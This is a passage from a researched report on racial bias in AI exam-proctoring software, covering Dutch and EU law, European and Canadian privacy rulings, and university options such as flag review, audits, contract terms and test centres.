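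Proving that a detector has a racial gap in error rates is different from proving that it failed a particular student. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study commissioned by the Institute, warns that accuracy calculated for a group is informative only about the group. Suppose a detector fails in 10% of exams for students with darker skin and 4% for students with lighter skin, independently each time. Over eight exams, 43% of the students with darker skin would have no failures, while 28% of those with lighter skin would have at least one. A single student's log could therefore easily look ordinary even though the detector was clearly biased.

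Even if glasses caused some of the trouble, skin colour may also have contributed, because the two can cause a failure together. In the kiosk experiment by Cook and colleagues, glasses added many more predicted failures for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, though Proctorio may use a different detector.

The Institute can assess a system more generally when the case calls for it. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked it whether the app's own matching algorithm was discriminatory. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024), the Institute reasoned that an app that works sufficiently worse for non-white users gives them less access to the service. It concluded that showing their profiles less often was indirect discrimination, but did not consider whether Breeze could justify it. A university could presumably ask the Institute the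 same question about its proctoring software.

If Pocornie had proved a disadvantage, the university could still have tried to justify it. Under the Dutch test that Weerts sets out, the aim must be legitimate, and the means must be suitable, proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary. Preventing fraud would easily count as a legitimate aim. But if a detector that made fewer mistakes was available, the university would find it much harder to show that its software was no more intrusive than necessary.

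### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the product and its users directly, whereas discrimination law relies on the student to complain. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" in education and vocational training. The list also covers AI that evaluates job candidates, so the Act avoids the gap between applicants and students in US law.

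The Act exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their behaviour. A suspicion score is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, so a vendor probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that its software only prepares material for a human reviewer.

| Who | Main duties | What this could mean for proctoring |
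|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Test for missed faces in dim rooms and across skin tones |
| Vendor | Use suitable data and examine them for bias | Include realistic webcam images of a varied group of students |
| Vendor | Give customers information about accuracy, where appropriate for specific groups | Publish error rates to universities, not just a claim of fairness |
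| Vendor | Make effective human oversight possible | Show why a session received a flag and let the reviewer reject it |
| University | Assign competent, trained people to oversee the system | Require someone who understands the flags to watch the recording |
| University | Inform students that it uses the system | Tell them before the exam |
| Public universities, and private ones providing a public service | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Consider who is likely to suffer from errors and how they can complain |

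A student could also ask the university to explain the software's role in a decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on her.

*AI Cards* (2024) illustrates what the vendor's paperwork might contain, using an invented product called Proctify. The product feeds head pose, gaze direction and facial landmarks into a model that raises an alarm for suspicious behaviour. The risks listed on its card include lower accuracy for darker skin, more false alarms for students with glasses, and overreliance on the output by instructors. These are unmeasured examples of risks a vendor should consider, and documenting them would not by itself reduce them.

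None of the high-risk duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply.

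Older products may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under which existing systems generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the new date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software at public universities, have a final deadline in August 2030. Vendors therefore have some reason to keep an old detector unchanged, even if a better one is available.

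Another amendment could help sooner. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, which can make it hard to check error rates by race. Orrick reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias in certain cases.

### Eye tracking and emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data in schools, universities and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces this ban to the imbalance of power between institutions and the students or workers who depend on them.

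On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the bans, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* reported. A university may use eye tracking in an online exam to detect unauthorised material, provided that the system does not infer emotions, according to a summary by EPALE, the EU's platform for adult learning. Software may therefore report that a student looked to the left for six seconds, but not that she seemed anxious. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists emotion recognition during admission tests among the forbidden uses.

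The boundary is less clear for software that labels a student as likely to be cheating. The Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the ban, argues for a protective reading that would make an output such as "likely intent to glance off-screen" unlawful. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's example, because the purpose of tracking eyes for hidden notes is to find cheaters. But the guidelines do not bind courts, so a vendor would be safer reporting where a student looked than inferring what she meant to do.

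Eye tracking that this ban permits may still be inaccurate. A gaze estimator with larger errors for Black students could comply with the ban, and would then fall under the high-risk duties once they apply.

### Data protection rulings

Universities have lost more decisively under European privacy law. During the pandemic, the University of Erfurt in Germany used WISEflow, an exam platform whose face recognition checked that the same person stayed at the computer. According to *Proctoring il legal?* (Köcher, 2026), the university offered alternatives. For example, students without a suitable camera or internet connection could take the exam on campus, on their own device and under supervision. The student who sued the university had chosen to take her exam off campus.

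The regional court in Erfurt dismissed her claim in October 2024, according to the University of Erfurt's *Software-supported monitoring for electronic remote exams* (2024). Thüringer Oberlandesgericht (2025), the state's higher court, reversed that decision in November 2025 and found the biometric monitoring unlawful. heise online's *OLG Ruling* reports that the court objected particularly to WISEflow's transfer of the data to Amazon Web Services. The student received compensation for psychological harm, according to the OECD's *German Court Bans AI-Based Biometric Checks in Online Exams* (2026). The legal newsletter of Germany's research network, DFN (2026), also reported the university's defeat in June 2026.

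The GDPR's strictest rules on biometric data cover data used to identify a particular person. The Erfurt ruling is therefore a greater threat to face recognition than to software that only detects a face or estimates gaze, although ordinary privacy rules still apply to such software.

In September 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus, a product closer to those in the US disputes. The authority said the university had not adequately informed students, had no valid legal basis for processing biometric data, and had transferred data to the United States. Bocconi challenged the decision. In 2024 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, sent the case back to a lower court but agreed with the authority that the software processed biometric data.

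Not every European challenge has succeeded. In 2020, student councils and a student asked an Amsterdam court to stop the University of Amsterdam from using online proctoring, and the judge refused. The decision came in summary proceedings, which produce quick, provisional rulings.

Ontario's privacy commissioner took a middle position on McMaster University's use of Respondus Monitor and LockDown Browser. A student had complained anonymously, so the commissioner opened the case in her own name and reported her findings in *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2024). Wissmath and Axford (2024) explain in *Exam monitoring software* that she accepted universities' use of such software but urged them to protect students' data better. According to Torkin Manes' *IPC Clarifies its Position on Notification and Consent*, McMaster had broken the province's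 privacy law by giving students inadequate notice, and its contract with Respondus did not protect all the information the software collected. The ruling did not end the monitoring, and the commissioner's office noted in *AI on campus* that McMaster had continued to use the software after the pandemic.

A student in Ontario who thinks the software loses track of her face because of her skin colour would need to use a different law, the province's Human Rights Code, which covers unintended racial effects in services such as education. No Ontario tribunal appears to have applied it to exam proctoring.

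## What can universities change, and does it help?

Universities can change the software's settings, how staff review flags, or the exam itself. Few have published results from before and after a change, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Switching off a feature

On 11 March 2021 the University of Wisconsin–Madison disabled an Honorlock feature that paused an exam when the software could not find the student's face. Three students had said that it paused their exams because it failed to recognise their darker skin, according to the Associated Press article *UW-Madison disables proctoring software amid complaints*. Honorlock replied that the students had been looking down or away and that skin tone had nothing to do with the pauses. The company also said it had no data showing such a problem at any university, according to The Badger Herald.

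The university didn't need to settle that dispute, because an honest student who looks down to think shouldn't lose exam time either. But the change removed only the interruption. The software can still flag a missing face. UW–Madison's *Honorlock* guide for instructors, updated in December 2025, warns that a student who leaves their seat to stretch or use a medical device may trigger the notice "Face not clearly visible".

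Switching off missing-face flags would do more. Without the "missing from frame" flags, the averages in the Louisville study would fall from 6.07 to 1.28 flags per exam for students with darker skin and from 1.19 to 0.36 for students with lighter skin. The ratio would still be more than three to one, but the difference would shrink from almost five flags to about one. But the software would no longer report a student who walks out to look something up. Gaze flags are easier to give up because there is little evidence that they identify cheating.

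### Asking students for more light

In their guidance for the University of Denver, Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew attribute face detection problems for people with darker skin mostly to lighting. Better light probably helps some students, though nobody seems to have measured how many flags it prevents in real exams. The kiosk experiment by Cook and colleagues suggests that better light can't make a poor detector fair.

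The advice also makes students correct for software that works poorly on them. Yoder-Himes and colleagues worry that the advice reminds these students of stereotypes. They also object to asking instructors to check darker-skinned students' videos more carefully. The extra check is meant to catch false flags, but it subjects the same students to more scrutiny.

A fairer approach is to test every student's set-up before the exam. Indiana University's *Proctoring and Equity*, written during the pandemic, recommends a practice quiz with little or nothing at stake and an alternative exam for students who need one. If the software loses track of a student's face during the practice quiz, the university has time to arrange another form of supervision instead of telling her to buy better lighting.

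### Reviewing every flag

In May 2021 ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling AI-only proctoring and would use trained human proctors for every session. Its own data showed that institutions reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that AI had flagged. The company estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours.

ProctorU had a commercial interest in human proctoring, but an audit of the University of Iowa found much the same. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reports that a central office had offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors of online courses in autumn 2019. In courses whose instructors declined, 14% of alerts were reviewed, compared with over 90% where the office did the reviewing. Iowa then made central review the default. The instructors who accepted help may have differed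 from the rest, but the gap is so large that the choice of reviewer probably explains most of it.

Adding more reviews does not necessarily make them more accurate. ProctorU's chief executive wrote in Times Higher Education that faculty have 85% fewer flagged incidents to review when a proctor is involved, but the figure doesn't show how many of the incidents dismissed by proctors were real cases of cheating. EFF welcomed ProctorU's decision but noted that human proctors can be invasive, and argued that students still need a way to appeal.

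Clearer instructions help reviewers reject false alerts, but not equally for all test-takers. Belzak and colleagues estimate that proctors using Duolingo's revised guidelines rejected 58% of the fake copying alerts about Indian test-takers, up from 40% before the revision, compared with 87% of those about Western test-takers. The remaining gap was statistically significant, although the groups were small. Dropping the software would not necessarily remove such bias. In a separate study, Belzak and colleagues found tentative signs that proctors favoured their own nationality less with an AI signal than when relying on their judgment alone.

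Duolingo's listed safeguards also include having several proctors judge the same person. Suppose a flag stands only if two reviewers separately uphold it, and each upholds 29% of false flags and 87% of true ones, as Duolingo's proctors did with copying alerts. About 4 of the 49 false flags and 11 of the 15 true flags in the earlier example would then stand. This estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but two people watching the same ambiguous glance will often make the same mistake.

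### Hiding the priority score

Hiding the score from reviewers should reduce automation bias, because they can't defer to a score they haven't seen. No one appears to have tested this in proctoring, and the nearest evidence comes from face recognition. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), volunteers judged pairs of faces that commercial programs had wrongly matched, without seeing the programs' decisions. They could catch these errors, but caught fewer when the programs used stricter settings, perhaps because the faces in the remaining false matches looked more alike.

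A university could run its own trial cheaply. A colleague would mix flagged clips with clips of unflagged students at the same point in the exam, and the reviewer would judge them without knowing which were flagged. If the reviewer found the unflagged clips suspicious just as often, the flags would not be helping to identify suspicious behaviour.

### Watching the video only when there is other evidence

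Yoder-Himes and colleagues suggest using the software to deter cheating and to confirm suspicions, rather than to screen every student. A flagged student is more likely to have cheated if there was already a reason for suspicion. In the earlier example, a flag raises the chance that a student cheated from 3% to only 24%. If two students' identical wrong answers had already raised that chance to 30%, the flag would raise it to 81%, provided that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

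If a university opens recordings only when other evidence suggests cheating, that evidence has to be reliable. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test of fourteen AI-writing detectors whose overall accuracy was below 80%. An instructor's hunch could be less reliable and also racially biased. A written rule about what justifies opening a recording, applied to the whole class, would limit that risk. The university would miss cheats who leave no other evidence, but the proctoring software already fails to flag many of them.

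### What a useful audit would measure

The most important figure in an audit is the false positive rate in each racial group, meaning the share of honest students the software flags, so the auditor has to know who was honest. Researchers could repeat the Twente experiment on a larger scale, telling some volunteers to cheat on a mock exam that all of them take in their own rooms and on their own computers. Testing the software in a supervised exam hall would be cheaper but would miss problems caused by lighting at home.

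The audit also needs enough people. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two groups' false positive rates, the number of honest students needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[f_A(1-f_A)+f_B(1-f_B)\right]}{(f_B-f_A)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a twofold difference, it works out as follows:

| False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Honest students needed in each group |
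|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |

The Louisville study had only 41 students with darker skin. That was enough to reveal a fivefold gap in flags, but an audit of that size could easily miss a twofold gap in false positive rates. Adding white students helps only a little. To detect a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, an audit with four times as many white students as Black students would still need about 320 Black students. Repeated recordings of the same student can't replace recordings of different students, so many universities would have to pool their data with others that use the same product.

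Brown's audit of HackerRank's webcam checks used public photographs because HackerRank had no self-declared demographic data from its candidates. The audit also left out disability. The system passed every part, but the auditors wrote that they did not certify it as "bias-free". A proctoring audit should test whole sessions instead of single images and count students who could not start the exam.

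An audit also needs a standard for judging its results. *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (Fauss and Choi, 2025) proposes a fixed cap on the false alarm rate in every group. This protects honest students in each group, but under a 5% cap, software that wrongly flagged 1% of honest students in one group and 5% in another would pass. An audit should therefore also report the ratio between the groups' false alarm rates.

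Audit results also go out of date as the software changes. North Dakota State University's *Honorlock Update Improves Exam Monitoring and Fixes Known Issues* (2026) describes a September release that reduces false flags, mainly by improving the detection of unauthorised programs. Auditors should record which version they tested, and the university should repeat the audit after major changes to the face or gaze models.

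### What to put in the contract

A university has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. It could ask for:

- flags, scores and failed attempts to start for every session, in a form that lets the university add students' self-reported race without giving it to the vendor;
- the settings and thresholds behind each flag, and notice before they change;
- recordings that stay available until appeals and audits are over, even if the contract ends first;
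- permission to test the product and publish the results;
- the vendor's own audit reports, with sample sizes and error rates for each group.

Access to recordings limits what researchers and instructors can review. The Louisville researchers could watch only 298 videos because the system deletes students' data when they graduate or leave. Normandale's *Discontinuation of Honorlock* (2026) told the college's instructors on 14 May that the service would end on 19 May, and advised them to download any session they still had to review. Proctorio already gives its audit reports to current and prospective clients, so a university could make the right to publish them a condition of buying.

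Longer storage also creates a privacy risk. The university could limit it to disputed sessions and a sample for the audit.

### Test centres, oral exams and open-book work

Each alternative to webcam flags moves some of the cost to other students.

| Alternative | Living far away | Working | Having a disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test centre | Travel, sometimes an overnight stay | Time off on a fixed date | Trained staff may be available, but familiar equipment may not |
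| Oral exam by video | No travel, but needs a reliable connection | An appointment, often in working hours | Easier for some who struggle to write, harder for some who stammer or are deaf |
| Open-book exam or project | No travel | Flexible hours, but often more of them | Breaks and the student's own equipment, but long tasks can be tiring |

How far candidates must travel depends on where the test centres are. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 93% of US candidates in November 2025 lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours. Those more than three hours away can ask to test at home, so the burden falls mostly on the roughly one in 15 who live between one and three hours away. ACCA's centres seem to be sparser in some areas. In PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* (2025), students said that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall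 had none, and one student described a 280-mile round trip.

The two bodies also treat disability differently. LSAC lets candidates test remotely if their accommodation, such as a person who reads the questions aloud, would disturb others. ACCA offers adjustments inside its centres instead.

Testing at home isn't always easier for disabled students. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues interviewed 16 US students with official accommodations. The students feared that the monitoring would misrepresent behaviour related to their disabilities, and this worry distracted them from the exam. Twelve reported anxiety or stress about tests in general, so proctoring was not the only cause of their anxiety or stress. Some had also taken online exams at test centres with cameras and human proctors, which can cause the same worry.

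Oral exams let a teacher ask how a student reached an answer, which makes copied work easier to expose. But examining a class of 150 for fifteen minutes each takes 37.5 hours, about four times ProctorU's estimate for reviewing recordings. Sollerman, in *How raters differ*, notes that oral assessment can reveal mathematical reasoning that written work misses but is hard to score consistently on a large scale. The examiner also sees and hears the student, so anonymous marking is impossible.

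If an exam permits notes and websites, there is no reason to flag a student for looking at them. But AI can now answer many open-book questions, so this format works best when the teacher also permits AI or follows the written work with a short conversation about it.

### Who is dropping remote proctoring, and who is keeping it

The largest changes among testing bodies have been moves to test centres. LSAC planned for more than 32,000 places when it moved most candidates back to test centres in August 2026, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. In August 2025, 26,559 people took the test, 39% of them remotely.

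Universities are making different decisions about online proctoring, often because of cost. The University of Colorado Boulder let its campus-wide Proctorio licence expire in August 2024. The university's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* cites limited use, rising fees and the effect on students as the reasons. Only 5% of courses used the software in 2023–24, and 80% of the instructors who answered a survey said they did not need online proctoring. The business school, which ran most of the courses that used the software, kept it for another year.

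Florida State University replaced Honorlock with live human proctors in summer 2026. According to its *Kick Off Summer with SmarterProctoring*, students pay for each booking and pay more if they book less than 72 hours ahead, which is awkward for students whose work shifts change at short notice. The university encourages instructors of face-to-face courses to use its free test centre or other kinds of assessment. Ohio University's *Updates to online proctoring* (2026) announced a switch from Proctortrack to Proctorio, which cut the usual student fee from about $6 to $3 per exam. The university advises instructors to reserve the software for high-stakes exams to limit expense and anxiety.

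The University of Hawaiʻi, by contrast, introduced Honorlock across its ten campuses in autumn 2026. Students in online courses can take an exam at any hour within the period their instructor sets, without travelling. Most exams are monitored by AI alone, and the behaviours it flags include looking away from the screen (University of Hawaiʻi, 2026). Instructors need approval from their campus to have a live proctor monitor the session and step in, because the campus has to pay extra for each student.

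UW–Madison still uses Honorlock too, but is more cautious about new features. A side camera could show whether a student who looks down is reading notes or working on scratch paper, but it requires a second device and films more of the student's room. The university is reviewing the feature's accessibility, fairness and privacy before allowing it, and expects to decide in spring 2027, according to UW–Madison's *Honorlock* page on the feature. Lamar University in Texas had already removed the side camera because differences in students' equipment caused problems that were hard to fix during an exam, according to its *Honorlock Update* (2026).
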